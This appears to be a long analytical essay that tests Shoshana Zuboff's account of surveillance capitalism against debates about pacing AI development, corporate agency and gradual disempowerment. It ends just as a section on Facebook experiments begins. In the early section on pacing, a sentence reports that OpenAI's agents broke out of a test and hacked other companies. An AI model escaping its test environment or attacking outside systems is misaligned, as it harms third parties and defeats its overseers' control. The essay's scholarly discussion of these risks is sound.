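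Some things about AI probably can't be undone. Willison (2025) quotes the data scientist Max Woolf, who called language models "a bell that can't be unrung" and argued that they would survive even the collapse of OpenAI, because they are useful and there will always be some demand for them. He seems to be right about existing models, especially those whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can copy these models. But nobody has to train a stronger one, and a company that wants to do so next year will need chips, power and a large staff, all of which a government can find.

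On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By August 2, it had 1,324 signers, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted to prepare ways of coordinating later and did not call for a slowdown now.

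The signers don't think the pace of AI is inevitable, or they would have had nothing to ask for, but they also don't think anyone can control it yet. Zuboff's remark that the makers "merely choose not to" fits them only in part. Each company can stop its own work. Axios reports that OpenAI had just paused training after its agents broke out of a test and hacked at least two other companies. But OpenAI couldn't make its competitors pause too, and the signers were asking governments to develop that kind of power.

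In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and says that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Zuboff would agree with that. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and she would surely object to "infeasible".

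Most of Amodei's reasons support the second one. He expects great benefits from AI, believes that companies can build it safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His remaining argument, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, applies the claim about rivals to countries. The claim is stronger there, because no government can fine a foreign company as easily as one of its own. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Whether a general pause is feasible depends on what governments could agree on and check, not on the technology alone.

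He proposes a US law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole. Governments regulate this way when they intend to keep an industry, so the proposal falls well short of what Zuboff wants for surveillance capitalism.

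The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Critics on the other side have a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026) insists that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

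Amodei supplies some of the evidence for this suspicion. He says that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." His own company therefore helps to cause the race that he cites as a reason not to stop.

Sacks and Karpf both ask who gains, as Zuboff taught her readers to do when they hear talk of inevitability. It's a good question to ask about talk of slowing down, too. But we can't tell from the answer whether a speed limit would work, because a company may profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer. If Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, Congress has a reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the law.

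## Who the authors are: executives, firms or economic imperatives

Zuboff answers inevitabilism by arguing that people made surveillance capitalism, so it matters which people she means. She gives more than one answer in her texts. The people who gained from surveillance capitalism didn't necessarily make it. Google's shareholders gained from the company's turn to it in 2001, but most of them bought their shares years later and had no part in the decision.

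### Three candidates

Sometimes Zuboff means particular executives, who can be named and asked about their motives. In her article on collective action, she uses Douglas Edwards's recollections of Google to show Page and Brin as "hawks" who insisted on collecting data aggressively and keeping it. Edwards recalls that Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot." Page had doubts about a lobby display that scrolled through people's search queries, and he tried to kill an annual conference where Google summarized the year's search trends. Schmidt, with his remark about what search engines retain, belongs in the same group.

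In other passages, Zuboff treats a company as the author. In the same article, she writes that Google "decided" to try to raise its ad revenue, chose secrecy and declared a right to take people's information. In chapter 1 of her 2019 book, she says Google invented surveillance capitalism much as General Motors invented managerial capitalism, the older order of large corporations run by salaried managers. She also writes of surveillance capitalists "and their market players," a phrase that also covers the businesses that buy the predictions.

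Chapter 1 calls the economic imperatives "the puppet masters that hide behind the curtain." In the article, surveillance capitalism is "compelled by economic imperatives," and the network of sensors grew up "under the lash of the extraction imperative." These descriptions imply that the people involved are not in charge.

Chapter 1 gives all three answers without explaining how they fit together. Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalists are "locked into" ever more intensive behavior modification, but a few paragraphs later she writes that they "could do anything they wanted, and they did." She also uses the word "author" in the chapter, but for surveillance capitalism itself, which she says has written a new chapter in capitalism's long saga.

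Zuboff comes closest to ranking the candidates in chapter 6 of the book, where she asks three questions about what she calls the division of learning in society. "Who knows?" is about who gets to learn from the data. "Who decides?" is about the authority to let people in or keep them out, and "Who decides who decides?" is about the power behind that authority. She answers that the surveillance capitalist corporations know, that the market form decides, and that the competitive struggle among surveillance capitalists decides who decides.

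Zuboff names no executive in these answers. She says the companies have the knowledge, but she attributes the decisions to a type of market and a struggle. A struggle can decide something only in the way a race decides who wins, where all the runners try to win and nobody picks the result.

### Five things an author does

Part of the difficulty is that the word "author" covers five roles, and Zuboff doesn't separate them. The word seems simple because a novelist usually fills all five. An author can be whoever makes a thing, whoever chooses its purpose, or whoever steers it, meaning they can change what it does next. The word can also refer to whoever endorses what the thing does, either by approving or by knowingly letting it continue, and to whoever answers for it, which means owing an explanation, and perhaps money, to the people it harms.

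The different roles of an author can easily fall to different people, as with a guard dog. A breeder raises and trains the dog. The manager of a scrapyard buys it to keep thieves away, and a night watchman holds the leash. One evening the dog bites a boy who has climbed the fence to get his ball back. The manager's brother hears about it and says it will teach the local kids a lesson. The boy's parents sue, and the company that owns the scrapyard has to pay.

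It would be pointless to ask whether the watchman, the company or the breeder was the author of the bite, because each was involved in a different way. The watchman could have held the dog back, and the company owes the family money. The breeder made the dog what it is, but may never have heard of the scrapyard.

Responsibility for Google's advertising business is divided in a similar way. Engineers built the system. Page and Brin set its goal when they told the AdWords team to find ways to make more money. Executives who came later directed it, the board and the big shareholders endorsed it, and the company answers for it in court.

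The imperatives are hard to place in this scheme. Competitive pressure has some influence over the steering because it makes some ends much more attractive than others, but it can't write software, approve of a result or pay a fine. Its influence is real but much more limited than Zuboff's image of a puppet master suggests.

### Steinbeck's bank

Zuboff's own example of people disowning what they made is a bank. In chapter 7 of her book, under the heading "Men Made It," she turns to John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), in which banks and landowners drive tenant farmers off their land in Oklahoma. Some of the agents sent to evict the families are kind, because they hate what they have to do. The agents explain that a bank must have profits all the time or it will die. When the tenants object that a bank is only made of men, the agents answer that every man in a bank may hate what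 it does, "and yet the bank does it." They say that men made the bank but can't control it.

Zuboff treats this speech as an excuse, but it is partly true. The agents didn't found the bank or choose its aims, and if one of them refused to deliver the message, the bank would send another. But they wrongly conclude from their own lack of control that nobody can control the bank.

In Steinbeck's novel, a tenant with a rifle confronts the young tractor driver who is about to knock down the tenant's house. The driver says he has his orders, and the tenant proposes to shoot whoever gave them. The driver replies that the order came from the bank, which gets its own orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close. The tenant asks where the chain of orders ends. The driver doesn't know, and suggests that perhaps there is nobody to shoot.

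Everyone the tenant hears about has a superior, so everyone can pass the blame along. In real life, though, a legislature could overrule the banks, even if their employees could not. In 1933 Minnesota passed a law that let its courts postpone foreclosures, and the Supreme Court upheld it the next year. The law came too late for families who had already lost their land.

The tenant works out for himself that, unlike lightning or an earthquake, what has happened to him is a bad thing "made by men, and by God that's something we can change."

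Zuboff makes the same argument, but less carefully than the tenant, whose "we" are not the men who made the bank. When she writes that men and women made surveillance capitalism and "they can control it," her "they" covers both the makers and the people who could stop it. Minnesota's legislators didn't need to have invented the mortgage to limit what lenders could do with one. Her case for democratic control therefore doesn't depend on identifying the makers, but her case for blame does, because we can't blame Page for a decision without showing that he made it.

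### Whether imperatives explain anything

The writer Evgeny Morozov (2019) thinks that Zuboff's own explanations resemble the bank agents' speech. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, he quotes her remark that telling Google to protect privacy is like "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck." He comments that such imperatives are almost evolutionary, and that no policy has ever shortened a giraffe's neck. His point is fair, because if Google collects data as naturally as a giraffe grows a long neck, it makes little sense to blame Google or regulate it.

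Morozov also shows that Zuboff began from almost the opposite position. In her 1988 book on computers at work, she presented companies as free either to use the new machines to take skill away from their workers or to share the information the machines produced and let workers act on it. The word "capitalism" appears only once in nearly five hundred pages, in a quotation from Weber, and managers make choices under very little economic pressure. By 2019 Zuboff had added the pressure but kept the language of choice, which may be why her account connects the two only loosely.

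Morozov's more serious objection is that the imperatives don't explain anything. *Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021), a Spanish summary of his essay, sets out the argument. Morozov finds two theses in Zuboff's book. The modest one only describes what companies like Google and Facebook do to consumers. The ambitious one is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism and that its imperatives have overtaken the older ones. The ambitious thesis needs evidence, and he thinks Zuboff fills the gaps with the circular claim that surveillance capitalists engage in surveillance capitalism because its imperatives demand it.

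Morozov's simpler alternative, as cristobalrn reports it, is that technology companies, like all companies, need to be profitable in the long run. They try to grow faster than their rivals, push their costs onto others and use their political influence, and they collect data where it helps. Investors kept funding Uber while it lost billions of dollars a year, and he thinks they were betting on the defeat of its competitors rather than on its data. Amazon uses what it learns from Kindle readers both to recommend books and to sell advertising. Zuboff's scheme treats these uses as separate categories, but a company seeking profit has reason to do both.

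The charge of circularity fits some of Zuboff's sentences but not her whole account. Her imperative of scale assumes that companies with less data predict worse and so lose customers, and this could turn out to be false. If predictions stopped improving after a certain amount of data, for example, the pressure to collect more would disappear. Morozov's theory may have the weakness he sees in hers. Almost anything a company does, even losing billions of dollars a year, can count as seeking profit in the long run, so it is hard to say what would count against his theory.

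If he is right, though, the founders matter less, because the pressure would come from capitalism in general, which is much older than Google and which nobody in particular invented. Page and Brin would have created a very successful business but not a new economic order.

The historian Kenneth Lipartito makes a related complaint in *Surveillance Capitalism* (2021), where he accuses Zuboff of "partial functionalism." A functional explanation accounts for something by the good it does, as when we say that polar bears are white because it helps them hunt on snow. This works for bears because darker ones caught fewer seals and left fewer cubs. In human affairs there may be no such process, and then the benefits of a practice don't explain why it exists.

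Lipartito takes his test from the social theorist Jon Elster, who set five conditions for explaining a practice by its effect. The practice must produce the effect, the effect must benefit some group, the people who produce it must not intend it, the group must not recognize where it comes from, and the effect must keep the practice going through feedback.

Lipartito criticizes Zuboff's long history of capitalism rather than her account of Google. In that history, people increasingly want to live as individuals, and new kinds of business arise to meet that need, as Ford once did with cheap cars. In *The Support Economy* (2002), she and her husband, James Maxmin, expected the next kind of business to give each customer something like a personal advocate, who would pay bills, compare prices and rebook canceled flights. Lipartito finds no mechanism that would make companies provide this. Morozov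 traces such thinking to the business historian Alfred Chandler, while Lipartito traces it to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that the division of labor held modern societies together.

This history may explain why Zuboff is so angry with particular people. If capitalism was due to produce something better around 2000, somebody must have diverted it. A historian with no such expectation would be less surprised that companies used a new technology to make money from their customers, and less inclined to look for a culprit.

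The imperatives meet only some of Elster's conditions for a functional explanation. There is feedback, since data improve Google's predictions, the predictions bring in money, and the money pays for the collection of more data. Lipartito also accepts that competition can weed out companies as natural selection weeds out animals. But the conditions about intention and recognition are not met. According to Zuboff, Google's leaders understood very well what the surplus was worth, and Page's worries about the lobby display would make no sense otherwise. Google's turn doesn't need a functional explanation, because the people who made it knew what the data would do for them and acted for that reason.

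The imperatives better explain what happened across the industry. Suppose a hundred start-ups try a hundred ways of making money, some for foolish reasons, and only those that sell predictions survive. A later observer would see every surviving company selling predictions, as if under orders, although no one had given any. But even here, Zuboff mostly describes managers who saw Google's results and deliberately copied its approach.

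### How much room the pressure leaves

The best reply on Zuboff's behalf is that pressure narrows people's choices without removing them. A truck driver who loses a day's pay if he arrives after six has a strong reason to speed, but a court will still fine him for it. The court might also question whoever set the deadline.

Page and Brin had a deadline of this kind in 2000, when their backers were threatening to withdraw. They needed money, but they could have made it without using their users' search logs. Overture's simpler auction, which didn't estimate who would click, was profitable by 2002, and Google could have copied it unchanged. Google would probably have earned less, but it might well have survived.

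Companies that came later also had some choice. DuckDuckGo, a search engine founded in 2008, says it doesn't keep users' search histories, and it matches ads to the search rather than to the person. It is still in business, though it is tiny compared with Google. In chapter 1 Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalism is a constant challenge to Apple and a source of "internal debate and conflict" there, which suggests that Apple has some choice too.

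Because the pressure comes from competition, it should also weaken as a company's competitors do. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, where it handled about nine queries in ten. He found that it could raise the price of its text ads without much fear of losing business. Google still competes with Meta and Amazon for advertisers' money, so the pressure hasn't vanished, but a company in that position can afford to keep less data about its users. The claim that Google acts because it must was therefore closer to the truth in 2000, when the company was losing money, than it is today. Zuboff's narrative instead has inventors at the beginning and companies "locked into" the system later.

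Page and Brin's departure is a partial test of how much the founders matter. They gave up their executive jobs at Google's parent company in December 2019. Google's advertising revenue grew from about $135 billion that year to about $265 billion in 2024, so the business evidently didn't need them to run it. But they kept special shares that gave them just over half the votes. They could have made the company collect less data, and nobody could have fired them for it, so they were still endorsing its practices after they had largely stopped running it.

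Rob Lucas thinks an account centered on founders leaves out the state. In his essay for New Left Review, he praises Zuboff for treating the beginning of surveillance capitalism as "the act of specific people in a specific conjuncture," but says this focus hides a longer history. Modern states gathered information on their populations from the start, and punch cards let them process it automatically long before Google existed. In the 1970s TRW, whose businesses ranged from aerospace to data processing, collected data on tens of millions of American consumers to sell to lenders, and it had close ties to the CIA.

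Lucas connects the omission to Zuboff's liking for great entrepreneurs. *The Support Economy* describes how the pottery maker Josiah Wedgwood and Henry Ford each saw what consumers wanted and founded a new kind of business on it, and Zuboff later hoped Steve Jobs would do the same. A history that credits individuals with such large changes can easily come to blame individuals for equally large harms.

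His point about the state is stronger for the early trade in personal data than for Google's decision about its logs. As the TRW case shows, Americans were selling detailed files on one another, with government connections, decades before 2001. But that isn't evidence that the state had much to do with Google's decision, which came after pressure from private investors. The security agencies' interest after September 11 did help Google to continue, as Zuboff herself says.

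Zuboff's later work gives the government a larger role. In 2022 she described surveillance capitalism as "what happened when US democracy stood down." On this account, members of Congress didn't make the system or choose its purpose, but they had the power to change its course and didn't use it, so voters are entitled to ask them why. Lucas would want her to go further, because he thinks the state helped build the system as well as failing to restrain it.

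### Whether a company can be an author

When Zuboff writes that Google decided something, she may mean only that its executives did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think such sentences can be literally true of the company. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that an organized group is an agent if it has something that works like beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. They also use a problem about voting to argue that a group's judgments needn't match those of its members.

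Suppose Steinbeck's bank has three directors and evicts a family if and only if the farm is losing money, a tractor could work the land at a profit, and the family has had fair warning. The directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Is the farm losing money? | Would a tractor pay? | Was there fair warning? | Should the bank evict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
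| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so under its rule the bank evicts the family. Yet all three directors believe it shouldn't, each for a different reason. The agents could therefore be right when they tell the tenants that every man in a bank can object to what the bank does.

The directors could avoid this result by voting directly on the eviction, and the family would stay. But the bank would then be on record as saying that all its conditions for eviction were met while refusing to evict, and it would have trouble explaining why it had evicted the neighbors. To be consistent, an organization must sometimes go against what its members think.

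The directors still control the bank. They adopted the rule, can see what it has done, and can change it at the next meeting. The decision belongs to the bank rather than to any one director, but the bank can't decide anything unless the directors act.

A company fits the five roles well. Through its board and managers it can make things, choose ends, steer and endorse, and it is especially useful when somebody has to answer for harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that certain organized groups can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to the responsibility of their members. He thinks this can close some "responsibility gaps", cases in which a group causes more harm than its members can be blamed for. In the eviction, each director voted honestly on three questions and was against the outcome. It would be hard to call any of them a villain, but the family lost its home and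 could reasonably hold the bank responsible.

Some philosophers doubt that a company is anything to blame apart from the people in it. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts what she calls "so-called group agency" with Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals came to coordinate their intentions, and she asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist. Courts can fine companies without settling this. The question matters more to Zuboff, because if a company is only a number of people acting together, "Google decided" is shorthand for the decisions of particular people, and she should name them.

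List (2021) extends the idea of group agency to AI. Corporations and AI systems are both non-human things that can pursue goals and affect society, and he tentatively argues that under certain conditions AI systems could be responsible moral agents, as he thinks corporations can. His argument doesn't depend on consciousness. He says conscious AI systems might have a claim to a stronger moral status, but regards that as very hypothetical.

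List would let companies use autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is designed to be moral or if somebody agrees beforehand to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that designing a moral AI system is too much to ask, and that a liability agreement can plausibly fill the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. The second objection is a good one, because an insurer can agree to pay for fire damage without having started the fire. Answering for a harm, in the sense of paying for it, is the only one of the five kinds of authorship that is easy to transfer by contract.

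The comparison with corporations also raises some doubt about how much "men made it" shows. The announcement for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* describes corporations as "entities we create and shape" that plausibly have agency over and above that of their members. If so, people can make something that then acts in its own right, and we can't infer that only its makers act. For companies the difference is small in practice, because a company does nothing unless some person signs, types or drives, and that person can refuse. An AI system can keep acting while everyone at the company is asleep, so List's comparison is weakest here.

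### The reading that fits best

Zuboff's texts make most sense if the authors are companies and the people who run them, working under economic pressure that none of them created alone. This reading suits her case for democratic control, since a legislature can forbid a company to keep search histories and punish managers who keep them anyway. It can't forbid economic pressure, but it can change the rules that produce it. Zuboff does say we can no longer identify surveillance capitalism with individual companies, but her reason is that so many companies now practice it.

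Surveillance capitalism can't be attributed to Google's founders alone. Their decisions explain why Google turned to its logs when it did, but not why a carmaker or an insurance company did something similar fifteen years later.

Treating the imperatives as the authors would fit Zuboff's phrase about puppet masters but undermine her argument against Schmidt. When she corrected his remark about search histories, she said that "surveillance capitalism does" the retaining, without naming a person or company. If an economic logic keeps the data, Schmidt can plead that he was only obeying it, as the agents in Steinbeck plead that they are only obeying the bank. She could have corrected him more plainly by saying that Google, the company he ran, keeps the data.

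Zuboff also seems to want the authors to be people. In chapter 1 she says she hopes to show the puppet master "in flesh and bone," which would be an odd hope if the puppet master were only an economic pressure. But if the authors are people under pressure, they are not all equally to blame. The pressure is a much better excuse for the founders of a start-up with three months' money left than for a company with nine-tenths of the world's searches.

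## Whether instrumentarian power needs a human author

Instrumentarian power is the hardest part of Zuboff's theory to attribute to particular people, because machines do nearly all of the work. Google's software picks the ad each user sees, and Niantic's game led Pokémon Go players to restaurants without an employee directing each one. If everyone who runs such a company quit, its servers would keep predicting and prompting for a while, which raises the question of whether that would still be the power Zuboff describes.

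Zuboff gives her fullest definition of instrumentarian power in chapter 12 of her 2019 book, where she calls it "the instrumentation and instrumentalization of behavior" and gives it four purposes: to modify what people do, predict it, make money from it and control it. In chapter 1, she writes that it serves "others' ends."

### The definition piece by piece

Zuboff calls instrumentation, the equipment of Big Other, "the puppet". People have to build it, but nobody has to supervise it constantly. A speed camera, for example, photographs cars at night when nobody in the traffic department is working.

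Instrumentalization is the use of people as means. Zuboff says it denotes "the social relations that orient the puppet masters to human experience," so her definition includes the puppet masters. Only something with a purpose can use people. A flood can drive a family out of its house, but it doesn't use the family for anything. A company can have purposes, so the puppet master needn't be one human being. Equipment alone could fill that role only if it can have purposes too.

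Once a prediction system works, it can make predictions without anyone's involvement. For example, a program that estimates your chance of clicking on an ad will produce the same number whether or not anyone wants it.

It is less clear whether modification needs an author. Rain has no author, yet it modifies behavior by making people carry umbrellas. But Zuboff speaks of modification as a purpose, and rain has none. An experiment that her former teacher B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 falls somewhere in between, because he designed the conditions but nobody chose the behavior that followed. He put hungry pigeons in cages where a timer delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Most of them developed rituals, with one turning counterclockwise over and over and another repeatedly thrusting its head into a corner. Skinner thought each bird was repeating whatever it had happened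 to be doing when the food came, though later researchers doubted this explanation.

Control has a similar double meaning. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without anyone's help, but someone who controls a company can decide what it does. Zuboff needs the second meaning because she says power now comes from owning Big Other, as it once came from owning factories.

Instrumentarian power is usually used to make money, which requires someone to receive it, but Zuboff's own examples show that this purpose is not essential. She describes China's planned "social credit" system, which would reward and punish citizens for their conduct, as the apotheosis of instrumentarian power, and says the Chinese state would run it to preserve itself, not to earn revenue.

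The remaining part of the definition, "others' ends", requires others who have ends. Zuboff comes closest to answering the question herself when she writes that complex systems "and the interests that author them" carry people toward the fulfillment of others' ends. So two parts of her definition, instrumentalization and others' ends, require an author of some kind. Both require much the same thing, that somebody is using people for a purpose that isn't their own.

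### Radical indifference

Zuboff calls Big Other's way of knowing people "radical indifference" because it measures what they do, not what they mean by it. In what she calls "equivalence without equality", a photograph of a newborn and a photograph of a coffin count the same if each keeps a viewer looking for eight seconds.

Zuboff traces the idea to Max Meyer, a University of Missouri psychologist who wrote the 1921 textbook *Psychology of the Other-One*. Meyer wanted psychologists to study a human being from the outside, as an organism among organisms, and to disregard the soul. He thought this would make people kinder, since inquisitors had tortured their victims for the sake of their souls. Skinner admired the book, and Zuboff took the "Other" in Big Other from it.

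Zuboff's best example from business is a memo that Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive, wrote in 2016. Bosworth argued that connecting people was good in itself, even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. Zuboff thinks the memo gives a rare, clear view of radical indifference as a management discipline. But when BuzzFeed published it in 2018, Bosworth said he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start an argument. That makes the memo weaker evidence of company policy than she suggests.

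The memo does show that indifference is harder for people than for software. Bosworth knew what a death was and had to persuade himself, or pretend to persuade himself, to disregard it. A program that counts clicks doesn't know what a death is. If every manager at Facebook left, its software would be just as indifferent as before, and no manager would be left to be troubled by what it did. Of the features Zuboff attributes to instrumentarian power, indifference least needs a human author.

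### Why it isn't totalitarianism

Zuboff distinguishes instrumentarianism, a market project that works by modifying behavior, from totalitarianism, a political project that worked through violence. She thinks critics are mistaken when they call commercial surveillance "digital totalitarianism", as they often do. Totalitarian rulers wanted to possess people from the inside. At a party in 1932, Stalin toasted a roomful of writers as engineers of the soul. In Orwell's *1984*, the torturer O'Brien explains that the Party doesn't kill a heretic until it has converted him.

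If Zuboff is right, instrumentarian power should be much easier to automate than totalitarian power. O'Brien needed guards, informers and years of patience to find out whether Winston Smith really loved Big Brother. A company that wants drivers to stop for hamburgers only needs to know whether the car turned into the parking lot.

The Chinese example blurs the contrast a little. According to a report Zuboff cites, by about 2017 China's blacklist of people who had defied court orders had stopped them from boarding planes 6.15 million times. An official said that a tenth of the people on the list had begun to pay what they owed. Refusing someone a plane ticket is a punishment, milder than terror but harsher than a nudge, and it works only because a state enforces it.

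### A recommender with and without its owner

Suppose Dana owns an app that shows cooking videos, and a frozen-pizza company pays her a dollar for each pizza that viewers order through it. The app has a recommender, a program that picks the next video. It tries different videos on different people and repeats whatever leads to orders. Soon it shows lasagna with homemade noodles at six in the evening to tired parents who had planned to boil spaghetti. They watch for a minute, get discouraged and order a pizza. Dana reads the figures every Monday, sees what is happening and sets the lasagna to start at 5:30.

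This is a small example of instrumentarian power. The parents wanted to make spaghetti, but the app records what people do, predicts when they will give in and helps make them give in, and Dana and the pizza company get the money.

Then Dana stops looking at the figures, and nobody takes over from her. The program keeps experimenting. In December it starts showing gingerbread cathedrals, which Dana would never have thought of, and orders go up again. I think the power is still instrumentarian, and still Dana's, even though nobody is directing the program now. It works toward the goal she gave it, the money goes into her account, and she could stop it with a phone call.

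However, Dana's absence lets the program stray from her purpose. She told it to count orders, so canceled orders raise its score even though they earn no one any money. In the spring, it finds some viewers who order pizzas when they are in a bad mood and cancel them a minute later. It learns which videos put these viewers in a bad mood and shows them more of those videos. The program now makes their evenings worse and benefits no one, even though Dana still owns it.

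Finally, Dana dissolves her company but forgets to turn off the servers, which she has paid for three years ahead. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown, which might not know that it now owns a recommender. At first the pizza company still gets its orders and no longer has to pay anyone for them. The app is still shaping people's behavior toward someone else's ends, in this case the pizza company's, although that company does nothing except make the pizzas.

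Then the pizza company fails too. With no new orders to learn from, the program repeats what used to work. At six o'clock a father watches the lasagna video, gives up on the spaghetti and taps the link. It leads to an error page, so his children eat cereal instead.

By this time the power is no longer instrumentarian, because it serves no one. Dana's old wish for money still explains why the lasagna appears, just as an army's old plan explains why a mine is in a field. But once the war is over, the army isn't exercising power over the farmer who steps on the mine, though it may well owe him compensation. The power stops being instrumentarian when what the program does to people no longer serves anybody's purpose, whether or not the owner is still steering it or even still around. For the viewers who canceled their orders, that happened while Dana was still at sea.

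The father can't tell any of this from his kitchen. Zuboff says surveillance capitalism takes away people's "right to the future tense", meaning their ability to decide what they will do and then do it. He decided to make spaghetti and didn't, which could also have happened when Dana was reading the figures every Monday. Zuboff's definition of instrumentarian power therefore identifies the wrong of someone using him, but the harm can continue once nobody is.

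If Zuboff widened the definition to cover anything that steers people toward results they didn't choose, it would also include traffic jams and long winters. It seems better to keep the definition and admit that Big Other could hurt people in ways the definition doesn't cover. A defender might say instead that the program itself has become the "other" whose ends are served. That is more plausible for an AI agent with a goal nobody chose than for a recommender that keeps suggesting lasagna.

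The difference affects how the lasagna can be stopped. While Dana is in business, a court can fine her or the pizza company can cancel the contract. Once she is out of business, there is nobody to fine, and the authorities have to find the servers and switch them off.

### Companies that need people less

Neglecting people, unlike manipulating them, takes no effort. So Zuboff's argument about reciprocity, the mutual dependence she illustrates with Ford's five-dollar day, seems to be the part of her theory most likely to hold without a human author.

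Zuboff thinks this dependence helped create democracy because it gave ordinary people something to withhold. For America, she draws on the historian T. H. Breen. The colonists bought so many British goods that they could hurt Britain by refusing to buy. They used boycotts to resist British taxes from 1765 on, and by 1774 they had a plan to cut off trade altogether. For Britain, she draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that nineteenth-century elites shared power partly because crushing the workers would have destroyed the wealth the workers produced.

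Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalists do not need people as customers and need relatively few as workers. She points out that General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its stock market value peaked. Google was worth more than twice as much at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000.

The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. Market value reflects investors' hopes, not how many people a company needs today. Google also relies on many workers it doesn't employ. In March 2019, it had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 regular employees, according to the New York Times. By the end of 2024, its parent company had some 183,000 employees, still only a quarter as many as General Motors had.

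The claim about customers is weaker. Dana's pizza company pays her for orders because people have wages to spend on pizza, and it would stop if they all lost their jobs. Google needs consumers in the same indirect way. It also needs users, because without searches it would have no search ads to sell. Zuboff replies that it is now mainly users who depend on the companies, and notes that some Americans have called 911 when Facebook was down. But the colonists also depended on British cloth and tea, and found them hard to give up. Users today have something to withhold too, but no good way to withhold it together.

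### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the same idea much further, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own societies without any AI system staging a takeover. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labor and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

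In their example, you can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truckers and baristas work for wages, and because you earned wages yourself. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending. If AI systems did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, money would by default stop going mainly to workers. Companies that kept human workers would lose to those that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies could use their new wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. As people lost influence over one of these areas, they would find it harder to keep their influence over the others.

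The decline of horses in the United States shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. In about 1915 the country had some 26 million horses and mules, supported by stables, blacksmiths, veterinarians and millions of acres of oats. By 1960 only about 3 million were left. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they had fed them in order to use their labor, and tractors replaced that labor.

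Zuboff agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on the central point that powerful institutions have treated people well largely because they needed them, and that people shouldn't expect the good treatment to outlast the need. Both also think that economic leverage supports political rights, and that competition pushes aside companies that hold back. Neither argument depends on anyone wishing people harm.

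But the companies Zuboff describes, though they may not care about people, still need them as a source of data, which is why they watch them so closely. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, nobody needs people even for data. Such an economy could run without any regard for people, and surveillance would no longer be the problem.

They also disagree about who gains power. In Zuboff's account, surveillance capitalists gain the knowledge and power that everyone else loses. Kulveit and colleagues recognize that AI could concentrate power among a few people, but they think people could also give much of it to AI systems, for example by letting them make hiring and investment decisions. An executive who delegates every decision because her competitors do may end up as powerless as her former staff. Zuboff could hardly accept this as a description of surveillance capitalism, since she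 insisted in *Big other* that large-scale data collection "is not an autonomous process" and came from a "deeply intentional" economic logic.

The obvious objection to comparing people to horses is that horses couldn't vote. People who saw their wages disappearing could tax the owners of AI and share out the money while they still had the power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar objection to gradual scenarios. It argues that they assume AI will progress unhindered, which is very unlikely because technology develops within a society that can obstruct it. Zuboff would probably see inevitabilism in these scenarios.

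I find the objection only half convincing. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist and don't claim that the outcome is certain. But they worry that resistance depends on the same leverage that AI would erode, so people who wait until they have lost their wages may find that their votes count for less too. Voters should therefore act early. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and a society can fail to act early without anyone choosing that outcome.

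### How strong the influence is

So far I have assumed that Big Other can change what people do. Zuboff's main evidence for this is a pair of Facebook experiments, and the effects in both were small.

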